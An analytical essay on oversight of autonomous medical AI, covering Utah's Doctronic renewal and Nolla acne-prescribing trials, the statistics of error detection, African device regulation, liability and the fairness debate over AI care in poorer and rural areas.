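An AI that renewed every prescription would have agreed with physicians about 75% of the time, assuming that physicians would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the AI was too cautious about. The AI's screening raised agreement to 91%, which is useful, but most of the agreement is due to most requests being easy.

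Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. The second physician apparently saw only these cases, so the extra review could raise the acceptance rate but not lower it, which makes 91% the fairer figure.

Even the 91% figure has a weakness, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about fainting, or the patient didn't mention it, the physician would probably have agreed with a dangerous renewal.

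In Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched a clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its first diagnosis matched only 81% of the time. The study didn't test renewals, so the 91% figure is more relevant.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a physician had approved every renewal, so that record reflects the work of both the AI and the physician. The cases where physicians disagreed with the AI are better evidence of what it would do alone. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the company rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at worst.

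The trial hasn't yet shown that patients benefit. At the launch, the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients renewed prescriptions on time and kept taking their medicines (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The state planned to measure most of these outcomes in later phases. The agreement doesn't include a comparison group, so even good results might only show that organised patients are more likely to use the service.

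In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one. Its 12-month term ended in October, and in late November the office's question page still described continuation as the office's decision, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's AI is still renewing prescriptions in December 2026. There is no sign that it has ever renewed one without a physician's approval, despite headlines about AI prescribing without doctors.

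### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this review a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

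The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask the same questions as a clinician, and that the board's role was advisory. The state's main reason was that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address the board's concern about what would happen when prior sign-off ended.

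In a fuller reply, the memorandum of May 2026 argues that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, because a covering clinician may approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of some medicines in an emergency without the prescriber's approval. The board was therefore comparing the AI with a standard that existing care often doesn't meet, as would a rule in Ghana requiring a radiologist's signature.

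But the memorandum also concedes part of the board's case. A pharmacist at least meets the patient, while Doctronic's AI relies on dispensing records and typed answers. Dispensing records don't show failing kidneys or low blood pressure, which matter most for the long-term illnesses that Doctronic's patients have. The office considered requiring access to full health records or a free video visit, but recommended only encouraging them because a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

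In response to the criticism, the state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from the trial. The memorandum also proposed that the AI ask people taking blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and that these patients see a physician after about 90 days. It included a request that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

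### Nolla Health's first prescriptions

Nolla met the board before the state approved its trial, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay (2026). The service opened on 5 October 2026. Patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses one of a set of approved treatments and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

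A first prescription is normally riskier than a renewal because nobody has yet diagnosed the patient or seen how they react to the drug. Utah compensates by letting Nolla prescribe only eight creams, gels and similar treatments applied to the skin, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a medical reason to avoid the treatments. Patients can ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any hour.

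According to HealthDay, a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports 500 patients and daily reviews in the second stage, followed by weekly checks of a sample. The state's question page supports HealthDay's weekly and monthly timing, and the 500 is probably the combined total for the first two stages. The page also says two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage.

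To reach the second stage, a company in Nolla's category must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no case in which the AI missed an exclusion. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. In early November, HealthDay still described all three stages as yet to begin, so Nolla is probably in its first stage in December 2026. Nolla's agreement runs until October 2027.

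### Is 95% agreement enough?

Utah's pass marks vary between companies. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail both of these tests and Nolla's.

A human physician might also fail these pass marks. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, a 98% pass mark requires more agreement than two doctors typically reach. A company could still meet it by escalating every difficult case, which is safe in Utah but a burden where few doctors are available to take those cases.

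An AI can also pass a small trial by luck. If physicians would disagree with 8% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of reaching at least 95% agreement in a trial of 100 patients. Agreement rates also weight all disagreements equally, so a dangerous prescription counts the same as an unnecessary request for a blood test.

### What a clean record proves

Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so it takes many more cases to measure. If an AI causes serious harm in a share p of cases, the chance that n cases include none is:

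(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no errors in n cases falls to 5% when the true error rate, p, is about 3 ÷ n. If physicians find no serious harm in 250 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. By the same formula, they must review about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in 1% of cases, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%.

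| Cases reviewed | Point in the trials | Highest rate consistent with no errors | Chance of seeing a 1% error | Chance of seeing a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of first stage | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | Doctronic, end of first phase for one group of medicines | 1.2% | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of second stage | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of second phase in the original agreement | 0.24% | Over 99% | 71% |
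| 3,000 | For comparison | 0.1% | Over 99% | 95% |

Five hundred cases may be enough for an acne cream, but 250 are too few for a blood thinner, because a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 people seriously harmed in every 100,000 renewals. A fair comparison would also need the error rate of ordinary renewals, but according to the memorandum, national data on how carefully clinicians review them are limited.

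These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error and that the AI stays the same. If reviewers notice only half the errors, they need twice as many cases. Doctronic's agreement also provides for regular updates without restarting the count. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The first 250 cases would then come from an earlier, more cautious version of the AI.

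### How slowly a 10% sample works

Once sampling begins, the time it takes to find an error depends on how many prescriptions the AI issues.

| Prescriptions per month | Reviews in a 10% sample | Months for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% error | Months for a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 15 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |

A 10% sample has a 95% chance of including an example of an error only after the AI has made that error about 30 times, whatever the volume and however rare the error is. With a 5% sample, it is about 60 times. At 200 prescriptions a month, an error that occurs in 0.1% of prescriptions could therefore go unseen in a 10% sample for more than 12 years, far longer than the three years that a Utah waiver can last. Larger programmes find errors sooner, but the errors also affect patients faster.

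Finding one error doesn't show that the AI has got worse. If an update doubled the error rate from 1% to 2%, a service that reviewed 100 prescriptions a month would find an average of two errors a month instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. The service would need about 800 reviews, or eight months, to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Monthly reviews also come late for the individual patient, who may have finished a 30-day supply before anyone checks the prescription.

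A programme can make better use of the same number of reviews by not choosing cases purely at random. Doctronic's list includes vitamin C as well as blood thinners, so physicians could check every blood thinner prescription and very few for vitamins. Nolla's third stage similarly requires review of every reported adverse event and disagreement. Neither method finds an unexpected error in a case that looks ordinary, so some random checks are still needed.

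Another AI could check every case. According to Fierce Healthcare, the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, and it plans an automated supervisor for them. Doctronic already has a language model review all of its AI's conversations. An automated supervisor could work immediately and cost little per case, but it might miss the same errors as the first AI. It would also make the remaining errors harder to find. If it caught 90% of the errors in a system that erred in 1% of cases, the error rate would fall to 0.1%, and physicians would need to review about 3,000 random cases, up from 300, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error.

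### Where doctors are scarce

Doctronic's proposal cites a shortage of primary care doctors in all but five of Utah's counties. But the company has more than 100 physicians in the state and sells video visits for $39, so a patient whose case the AI escalates can still reach a doctor.

The intensive initial review isn't the main obstacle to using this method elsewhere. At an assumed 5 minutes per case, reviewing 1,250 cases takes about 104 hours. A health ministry could have doctors in the capital do this review once, then use the results in every district where patients and medicines are similar.

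Escalation takes more of doctors' time because it never ends. Suppose the ministry's service receives 1,000 requests a month and escalates 28% of them, as Doctronic's did. Doctors would spend 23 hours a month on those cases and 6 hours on a 10% sample of the rest, about two-thirds less than the 83 hours needed to review everything. A country whose doctors can handle only a fifth of the requests would still have too few doctors, even if the AI stopped making all the escalations that Utah's physicians considered overly cautious.

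The method also depends on resources that are standard in rich countries. Doctronic's AI checks a printed label against a national dispensing network, but the Utah office still worried that the AI had too little information about the patient. Where clinics keep paper records and medicines are sold loose in a bag, it would have to rely on the patient's memory. A renewal service also needs an existing prescription, which many people with untreated high blood pressure don't have. Software that started their treatment could help far more people, but its mistakes would be more serious than a rash from an acne cream.

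Someone also has to find out what happened to the patients. Damage from a wrong blood pressure drug may take months to appear, and the patient may go to another clinic or to none. If a prescribing service lost track of most of its patients, as the South African eye study did after referral, it would report few harms no matter how dangerous it was.

Finally, the method needs a regulator with the staff to read monthly reports and the power to stop a company. Utah has both, but it has already asked its licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Utah also has physicians to fall back on. If something goes badly wrong at Nolla, they return to approving every prescription, and the service can continue. In a district with no doctor, the same rule would close the service, and patients who relied on it for heart or diabetes medicines could run out. A ministry would need to arrange another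 supply before the first patient enrolled, for instance by letting nurses or pharmacists extend existing prescriptions while it investigates.

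## Moving oversight from the bedside to regulators and institutions

Kabata and Thaldar propose that every country's government take on a role like that of Utah's regulator. Governments would check medical AI before clinics use it, and a clinic without a doctor wouldn't have to find one to approve each result.

### The right to science

International human rights law includes a right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress and its applications. Kabata and Thaldar argue that where people need an application to enjoy another right, such as the right to health, the state has a core obligation to ensure access. On their account, the state must also remove laws that unjustifiably deny access and provide legal remedies for anyone the technology harms. They also argue that the duty to ensure access implies a duty to ensure safety and quality, which the state meets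 by certifying and regulating AI before clinics use it.

Kabata and Thaldar contrast the EU, which mainly controls the use of medical AI to prevent harm, with China, which promotes its use to widen access, especially in rural areas short of medical expertise. They prefer the Chinese emphasis, as long as the state also deals with the risks.

Denying access is justified when a government bars a program because nobody has shown that it works, or requires sign-off for a task where unreviewed software does more harm than good. The right to science doesn't determine which tasks those are, but it does require the state to explain a rule that keeps people from care, which few oversight mandates now do.

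Certification would also replace only part of the work that Kabata and Thaldar assign to the human reviewer. A regulator can find recurring errors, such as lower accuracy in people with HIV. It can't notice that one patient moved during the X-ray, ask whether she can afford the journey to hospital, or explain what the result means. A nurse could do most of that, so under the proposal the clinic would still need a person, though not a specialist.

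Kabata and Thaldar don't explain how the state should test the software or monitor it afterwards. The American law professor W. Nicholson Price II has a more concrete plan, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool, with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. He cites a program that detected pneumonia well in the hospital that developed it but failed in others because it had learned features of the building rather than the disease. On Price's approach, a trial in which a radiologist worked alongside the software would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a village without one.

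### What African regulators can do now

Most African countries now have an authority with legal power to regulate medical devices, but few can do everything the job requires. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025), 85% of the region's 47 member states have such an authority, up from 51% in 2021. Only seven national regulators had reached level 3 on the WHO's scale, which means a stable, well-functioning system. Thirty-seven were at level 1, with only some elements of a system in place. Only 25 countries regularly checked all types of medical product on the market. The office also listed inadequate funding and limited capacity to regulate innovative products among the region's problems.

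Those levels mostly reflect work on medicines and vaccines, and the position for devices is worse. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko, 2025) reports that no national authority in sub-Saharan Africa had reached level 3 for devices, and that only Ghana's authority systematically reviewed medical AI. No country anywhere had reached level 4 for devices until Singapore did in March 2026 (WHO, 2026).

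Staff shortages affect even the stronger regulators. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* compared six authorities at level 3 for medicines or vaccines, including those of Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, and found that they had too few staff to carry out their full mandates. A country short of radiologists may also be short of people who can judge radiology software. But a regulator needs only a few such people for the whole country, while prior sign-off needs them in every district.

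In South Africa, the medical device regulator's legal authority far exceeds the oversight it carries out. The regulator, SAHPRA, has had authority over all medical devices since 2017. allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reports that more than 200,000 different devices are in use, and that SAHPRA licenses the companies but, with a few exceptions, doesn't assess the devices.

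SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) states that every AI device needs the regulator's authorisation before anyone in South Africa uses it. It also states that product registration hasn't begun. For now, companies apply for a licence and list their devices. SAHPRA has since studied how registration could work and released its *Medical Devices Registration Feasibility Study report* in March 2026. The plan for that study covered 32 devices for HIV and tuberculosis, including X-ray equipment for screening, so tuberculosis software could be among the first AI to benefit from registration.

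### Checking the software after approval

Kabata and Thaldar's proposal would be weakest after approval, when an update or a new group of patients can change how well software works. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Regional Factsheet on Medical device regulation* summarises an older survey of 40 African regulators, which found that only 11 had all the elements of a system for monitoring devices on the market. Countries have passed laws since then, but the 2025 figures on market checks suggest that monitoring still lags.

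SAHPRA expects manufacturers to do much of the monitoring. They could compare a sample of the AI's results with the true answers, follow what happens to patients, and record how often clinicians reject the AI's suggestions because of a concern. The rejection rate can't be measured in a clinic where nobody reviews the output. The other two methods need laboratory tests, specialist time or patient records, which are often missing in the same clinics.

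Central monitoring does have one large advantage over review in each clinic, which is that it can spread the checking across many districts. In the district used earlier as an example, the software clears 34,000 people a year, of whom 40, or one in 850, have the disease. Finding about ten of these missed cases would mean checking 8,500 cleared patients with a perfect test, a quarter of everyone the software clears there. If 20 similar districts used the same software, each would need to check only 425 people, or 1.25%. At $10 a test, the checks would cost $85,000 in total, or $4,250 per district.

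Ten cases would be enough to show a serious nationwide problem, such as an update that made the software miss three times as many people. They wouldn't reveal a faulty X-ray machine in one district, because that district might contribute only one case. A ministry would still need local staff to report odd results and someone to read the reports.

### Relying on approvals from elsewhere

A regulator that can't assess a product itself can accept another regulator's decision, a practice called reliance. For AI in its two higher risk classes, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, asks for proof of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or of prequalification by the WHO. Its draft *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline*, circulated in November 2025, covers reliance both before and after a product reaches the market.

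The WHO publishes a list of device authorities to support this. The July 2026 version (WHO, 2026) names 12, including China's and Russia's but none from Africa. The WHO leaves the final decision, and the responsibility for it, with whoever uses the list.

Relying on another regulator's review works best for things that are the same in every country, such as the quality of the code, its security and the manufacturer's record-keeping. Accuracy varies between countries, and the same version of CAD4TB needed different thresholds in neighbouring South Africa and Lesotho. SAHPRA therefore asks manufacturers who trained their software abroad whether it performs equally well on local patients, and it can demand more information even when another regulator has approved the product.

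A program's approved use matters as much as its accuracy. If the FDA has cleared a program to help radiologists, that clearance doesn't cover using it in place of a radiologist. An African regulator would have to read the conditions of a foreign approval, not just check that it exists.

The need for foreign approval also burdens local developers. A company in Cape Town that trained its software on South African patients would have to get approval overseas, or from the WHO, before SAHPRA would accept it in a higher risk class. That could keep out the products most likely to suit local patients. The problem may not last, because the registration process in SAHPRA's feasibility study had a second route, in which accredited South African bodies assess devices without recognised foreign approval.

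### The WHO as a shared examiner

Prequalification is the WHO's vetting programme. It began in the 1980s as a guide for UNICEF's vaccine purchases and later expanded to medicines, diagnostics and insecticide products. Poorer countries can use its findings instead of repeating the whole assessment, though each country still has to authorise the product. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, criticises the programme for its narrow scope, its delays and the lack of automatic national approval.

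Mateen and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI. A drug acts on much the same biology everywhere, but an AI's accuracy depends on the images or records a clinic gives it. Manufacturers also update their software, and the FDA can approve planned changes in advance, so the version in a clinic may no longer match the one the WHO examined. Mateen and colleagues also criticize the WHO's first AI standard, which covers tuberculosis software, for using outdated methods to set the size of validation studies and for leaving out whether the software benefits patients.

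They propose two reforms. Under the more modest one, a country could rely on the WHO's assessment only if its own regulator could monitor the software once clinics were using it. This condition is sensible for safety, but it would repeat at the national level the problem that Kabata and Thaldar found at the bedside. The countries with the weakest oversight most need someone else's assessment, but they couldn't use it.

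The bolder reform concerns generative AI, such as the language models in Kano and Nairobi. Companies would give the WHO confidential files on how they built a model, and the WHO would audit the files and perhaps run its own tests. Once at least one country had validated the model locally, the WHO could issue a digital certificate for that exact version. Other countries would then need only a smaller study of their own patients. This division of labour seems better because few national regulators could do the technical review alone, but it depends on companies agreeing to share their files.

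Mateen and colleagues would also rather spend scarce money on regional centres than on a full WHO programme for AI. One of them, Delese Mimi Darko, has an interest in that recommendation because she heads the African Medicines Agency. Adepoju (2026) explains in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* that the agency opened in Kigali in October 2025 to make regulation less fragmented across the African Union's 55 states. GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* reports that Africa's level 3 regulators had already signed an agreement in February 2025 to rely on each other's work.

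African health ministers endorsed a ten-year strategy in 2026 that includes joint assessments and more reliance on trusted authorities, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. If Ghana's reviewers could assess a product once for a dozen countries, state oversight would become much more realistic. For now, a ministry that wants institutional control has to combine a foreign approval, a local accuracy study and whatever monitoring its disease programmes can afford.

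### Brown and Yamoah's three principles

When no clinician reviews an AI's output, Brown and Yamoah argue, it is unclear who is accountable, and the patient is left without recourse. They propose three minimum conditions for autonomous AI:

- Someone tells the patient, in plain words and in the patient's own language, that a computer has analysed their data and that they can ask for human review.
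- A patient or clinician can have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it.
- The patient gets an explanation of what the system found and why, and clinicians get details of its training data, accuracy and known limits.

Brown and Yamoah want hospitals and ministries to check for these when they buy the software. This is practical because a buyer can write conditions into a contract without waiting for an AI law. Brown and Yamoah would accept a health worker telling patients aloud, or an app showing a short notice, instead of a long consent form.

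Notifying patients matters most where there is no health worker. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by mobile phone and recommend whether to seek care. Users may not realise that no clinician has seen the answers.

At one point, Brown and Yamoah write as if human review should be made mandatory where it is not, which would bring back prior sign-off. But their principle requires only a way to request review. Read this way, it is compatible with Kabata and Thaldar's proposal, because a state could make a way to request human review a condition of certification. Brown and Yamoah present the principles as hypotheses, without new data, and leave to later research whether poor clinics could provide human review.

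### What review on request would cost

Telling patients need not take up specialists' time. At half a minute each, telling the example district's 40,000 patients would take 333 hours a year, but a radiographer could do it, or could speak to patients as a group in the village hall.

The total time needed for review depends on how many people request it. The district's radiologist has 300 hours a year. The table shows the time needed if each request takes 3 minutes, which is enough to read the image, or 10 minutes, which also allows time to find the file and talk to the patient or the clinic.

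| Share of patients who ask | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 67 |
| 5% | 100 | 333 |
| 15% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 3,333 |

A service that cannot review every case can still offer review on request if only a few patients in a hundred want it. There seems to be no published estimate of how many would. If the radiologist already spends all 300 hours on images that the software flags, the service would have to drop some of that work to make time for requests.

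How many missed cases the reviews find depends on which patients ask for one. If a random 5% of the people the software clears asked, the radiologist would spend 85 hours on 1,700 images, and only two of those patients would have the disease. If people who were ill asked ten times as often, because they still had a cough, the same effort would reach about 20 of the 40 missed cases. The right to ask for a review is therefore more useful for illnesses with symptoms that patients notice. Someone with early diabetic eye disease usually has no symptoms and no reason to doubt an all-clear.

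The reviewer needn't always be a radiologist. A clinical officer could see the person with the cough and order a sputum test. Testing all 1,700 people at $10 each would cost $17,000. For a treatment plan, a conversation with a nurse might help the patient more than a distant specialist's second opinion on the notes.

Confident patients are more likely to ask for a review than shy ones, and in many clinics the confident ones will be richer and better educated. Brown and Yamoah complain that a patient's protection now depends on whether they happen to know about the AI. A right that patients must claim for themselves could have the same fault. Letting health workers request a review on a patient's behalf would help, as long as their managers didn't count each request against them.

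### Developers who want human validation kept

For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and entrepreneurs building medical AI in 13 countries, including Kenya, Uganda, Ghana and Bangladesh. They found strong support among the interviewees for having professionals validate AI-assisted diagnoses. The interviewees worried about models trained on patients in rich countries, and about products that scored well on tests but weren't useful in practice. One team reviewed its AI's answers every day and corrected them when necessary.

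These views deserve weight because they come from people who know how their products fail and would seem to gain from looser rules. But developers also benefit when a clinician signs off, because the signature shifts some of the blame to the clinician. All the interviewees came from projects funded by one Canadian agency, and none took part as a frontline health worker. They also described a shortage of local people trained to oversee AI, which is the problem Kabata and Thaldar start from.

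There is less evidence on health workers themselves. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* (Shahid, Nisha and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with 22 clinicians in rural China, who doubted that an AI advice system suited local conditions or deserved their trust. Their doubts are a reason to keep clinicians' power to overrule the system, but not evidence that they would want to approve every output or have the time to do so.

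### Who answers for harm

Software might miss tuberculosis on a woman's X-ray that nobody else checks, and she might die the next year. Shahid and colleagues found that existing rules often leave it unclear whether the clinician, developer, institution or regulator is responsible for such a death. National laws differ, but holding any of the four responsible raises a recognisable problem.

The radiographer took the picture and followed the protocol. A court would normally ask whether she took reasonable care, and she probably did. Holding her liable would punish the person with the least control over the software.

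The manufacturer is a more natural defendant, but the woman's death doesn't prove that the product was defective. Software with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten even when it works as advertised. Her family would have to show that it performed worse than promised or that the company hid a weakness. They might also have to sue a company on another continent.

The clinic or ministry chose the software, trained the staff and set the threshold for laboratory testing. If it set the threshold high to reduce the number of tests, it accepted that some people would go undiagnosed. It is therefore the best candidate for liability in many of these cases, though a poor district hospital may have no money to pay a claim.

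In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. They warn that constant human oversight is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" where clinicians have huge patient loads (quoted in a summary posted by Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They also propose that communities govern these systems and be able to suspend harmful ones, and that clinicians treat AI as one voice among several.

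Institutional liability would give hospitals a reason to fix what only they control, such as workload, training and thresholds. It could also deter hospitals from buying any software, or lead them to require a clinician's signature purely as legal protection. A community that suspends the only screening service in the district also needs a replacement.

A manufacturer can settle part of the liability question in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it properly. This makes sense for an autonomous product, since no doctor has checked the result and the company knows most about how the system is likely to fail. But the promise depends on proper use, and the authorisation covers only particular patients and a particular camera, so a clinic with a cheaper camera could find that the promise doesn't apply. Its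 value is also limited by the company's insurance in the patient's country.

None of this compensates the patient when nobody is at fault, which will be common if the software performs to its certified standard. Kabata and Thaldar would require states to provide legal remedies, and a no-fault fund would fit their argument well. If five of the district's 40 missed patients suffered lasting harm and each received $4,000, the fund would cost 50 cents per X-ray. The state has good reason to pay for it, because it certifies the software and accepts its error rate on everyone's behalf.

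### Can an institution own a treatment decision?

Responsibility can mean more than paying compensation after harm. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary in which the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that treatment is different because it often has no single correct answer. Someone has to decide which risks a particular patient should take, and sometimes to depart from the guidelines because the patient's illnesses or goals don't fit them. A clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again will weigh those choices differently from an AI system, which faces no consequences.

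Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it. A doctor who approves AI plans in batches doesn't meet that condition, so the argument gives little support to a rule that merely requires a signature. It also has little force for tuberculosis screening, where every patient with a high score gets a sputum test.

The argument is strong for treatment. A ministry can pay compensation, but it can't discover that a patient will stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy at work. Parsons and Rodman write about doctors, but their reasoning also applies to clinicians without a medical degree. A clinical officer who knows the patient, understands the plan and will see her next month fits it better than a specialist 500 kilometres away who will never see her. Where there is no clinician of any kind, their argument shows what the patient loses, but not that she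 would be better off untreated.

### The fairness dispute

Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that denying AI to poorer countries can be as wrong as denying them any other life-saving treatment. In many places, he says, the choice is between care with AI and no care, so it is a mistake to compare AI with a good doctor. A standard that only rich countries can meet does not protect patients in a district without doctors. Vota still wants health workers to handle communication, culture and hard choices, and local communities to help design the systems.

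In a comment on Vota's essay, Chris Zielinski insists that a human must always manage the AI because it can't take responsibility. But he also asks what staff a clinic saves if a physician has to be present every time. He leaves this central difficulty unresolved.

Opponents fear that "better than nothing" will become the permanent standard for poor and rural people. If software keeps a clinic open, a finance ministry may face less pressure to train a doctor for it, and the shortage that justified the exception will continue. This is plausible because training a specialist takes many years and software arrives in months, but there is little evidence so far on whether ministries respond this way.

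The comparison with no care also assumes that the shortage of doctors can't be changed. That is nearly true in Botswana in the short run, since no budget could produce dozens of radiologists by next year. In a rich country, the shortage results partly from decisions about pay, hospitals and insurance, which a government could change.

Autonomous AI doesn't in itself put patients in a lower tier. Americans with diabetes can have an autonomous eye examination in an ordinary clinic, but they also have a regulator that tested the device, an eye specialist they can be referred to, and courts that can hear a complaint. Patients in a poor district that gets the same software without these safeguards have less protection.

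### AI for rural America

The dispute is now part of American health policy. In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. Mehmet Oz, who heads the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, has called AI avatars the best way to help some rural communities and said AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold. NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) also reports his suggestion that robots perform ultrasound scans on pregnant women. He said he wouldn't need to see the picture, only to know whether it was good enough to rule out a problem.

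The agency later told NPR that it wants to extend clinicians' reach, not replace them, and supports AI under clinical oversight. A doctor who reaches five times as many patients has a fifth of the time for each, so clinical oversight can mean careful approval of everything the AI does only if each review is very quick.

Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, calls the idea a two-tiered system and objects to treating rural people as guinea pigs. She also points out that a nurse's salary stays in the town, while payments for software leave it. More than 190 rural hospitals, about a tenth of the total, closed between 2005 and early 2024, so many towns have already lost such salaries.

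The same law that created the rural fund is expected to reduce federal spending on Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, by more than $900 billion over a decade. That is around $90 billion a year, compared with $10 billion for the fund. The cuts affect cities too, so the two figures don't show the net effect on rural areas. But the comparison makes it harder to present AI as the only alternative to no care.

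KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* found that states' plans are mostly modest, such as software for notes, billing and referrals, but some go further. Mississippi wants AI to guide emergency medics' decisions on triage and treatment, and Utah is interested in paying for AI prescription renewals. Several states will fund groups that help rural hospitals choose and monitor AI. This is a small version of institutional oversight, and probably a better use of money than leaving each hospital to assess vendors' claims alone.

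KFF Health News interviewed six people in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of 3,400 where advanced care is at least an hour's drive away. They said the biggest problem was cost or long waits due to short staffing. Tara Haffner wanted her care to stay between her and her doctor. Roy Ehlers didn't trust AI at all. Doug Nikkila, who worried about neglect in nursing homes, could see a use for AI that reminds staff to check on residents or detects falls. Six people are too few to represent rural America, and people who prefer a doctor to an AI might still prefer an AI to no care.

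### Evidence that would support each side

Vota's side needs trials that compare AI with the care people now get in places with no doctor, measuring deaths, complications or treatments completed. Such trials would have to be large. If 10% of patients came to serious harm under existing care and AI reduced that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they assigned whole districts rather than individuals. A third group, whose AI results a clinician reviewed, would show whether the benefits of review outweighed the harm from leaving patients waiting.

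The case for lowering the standard would fail if patients in the AI group did no better than those receiving existing care, or if the benefit disappeared once clinics ran the software without a research team. A good result would support the exception only for the task tested in the trial.

Testing the fear that AI will create a permanent lower tier of care would take longer. Researchers could follow districts that adopted AI early and similar ones that adopted it late for five to ten years, counting training places, funded posts, and the nurses and doctors who stayed. Fewer posts in the early districts would support the critics, while equal or rising numbers would weaken their case. Researchers could also check whether wealthier patients in the same country avoid the AI and pay to see a doctor.

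The American programme could supply some of this, because 50 states are spending money in different ways. But KFF Health News found that many applications promised to track only how widely organisations adopted AI. Vermont asks recipients of its funding for AI note-taking to report how many clinicians and patients the tools serve, but not whether they save time. Connecticut, by contrast, will record how often patient monitors give accurate alerts. Published research is also limited. One review found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care from 2010 to April 2025, and few of them examined outcomes.
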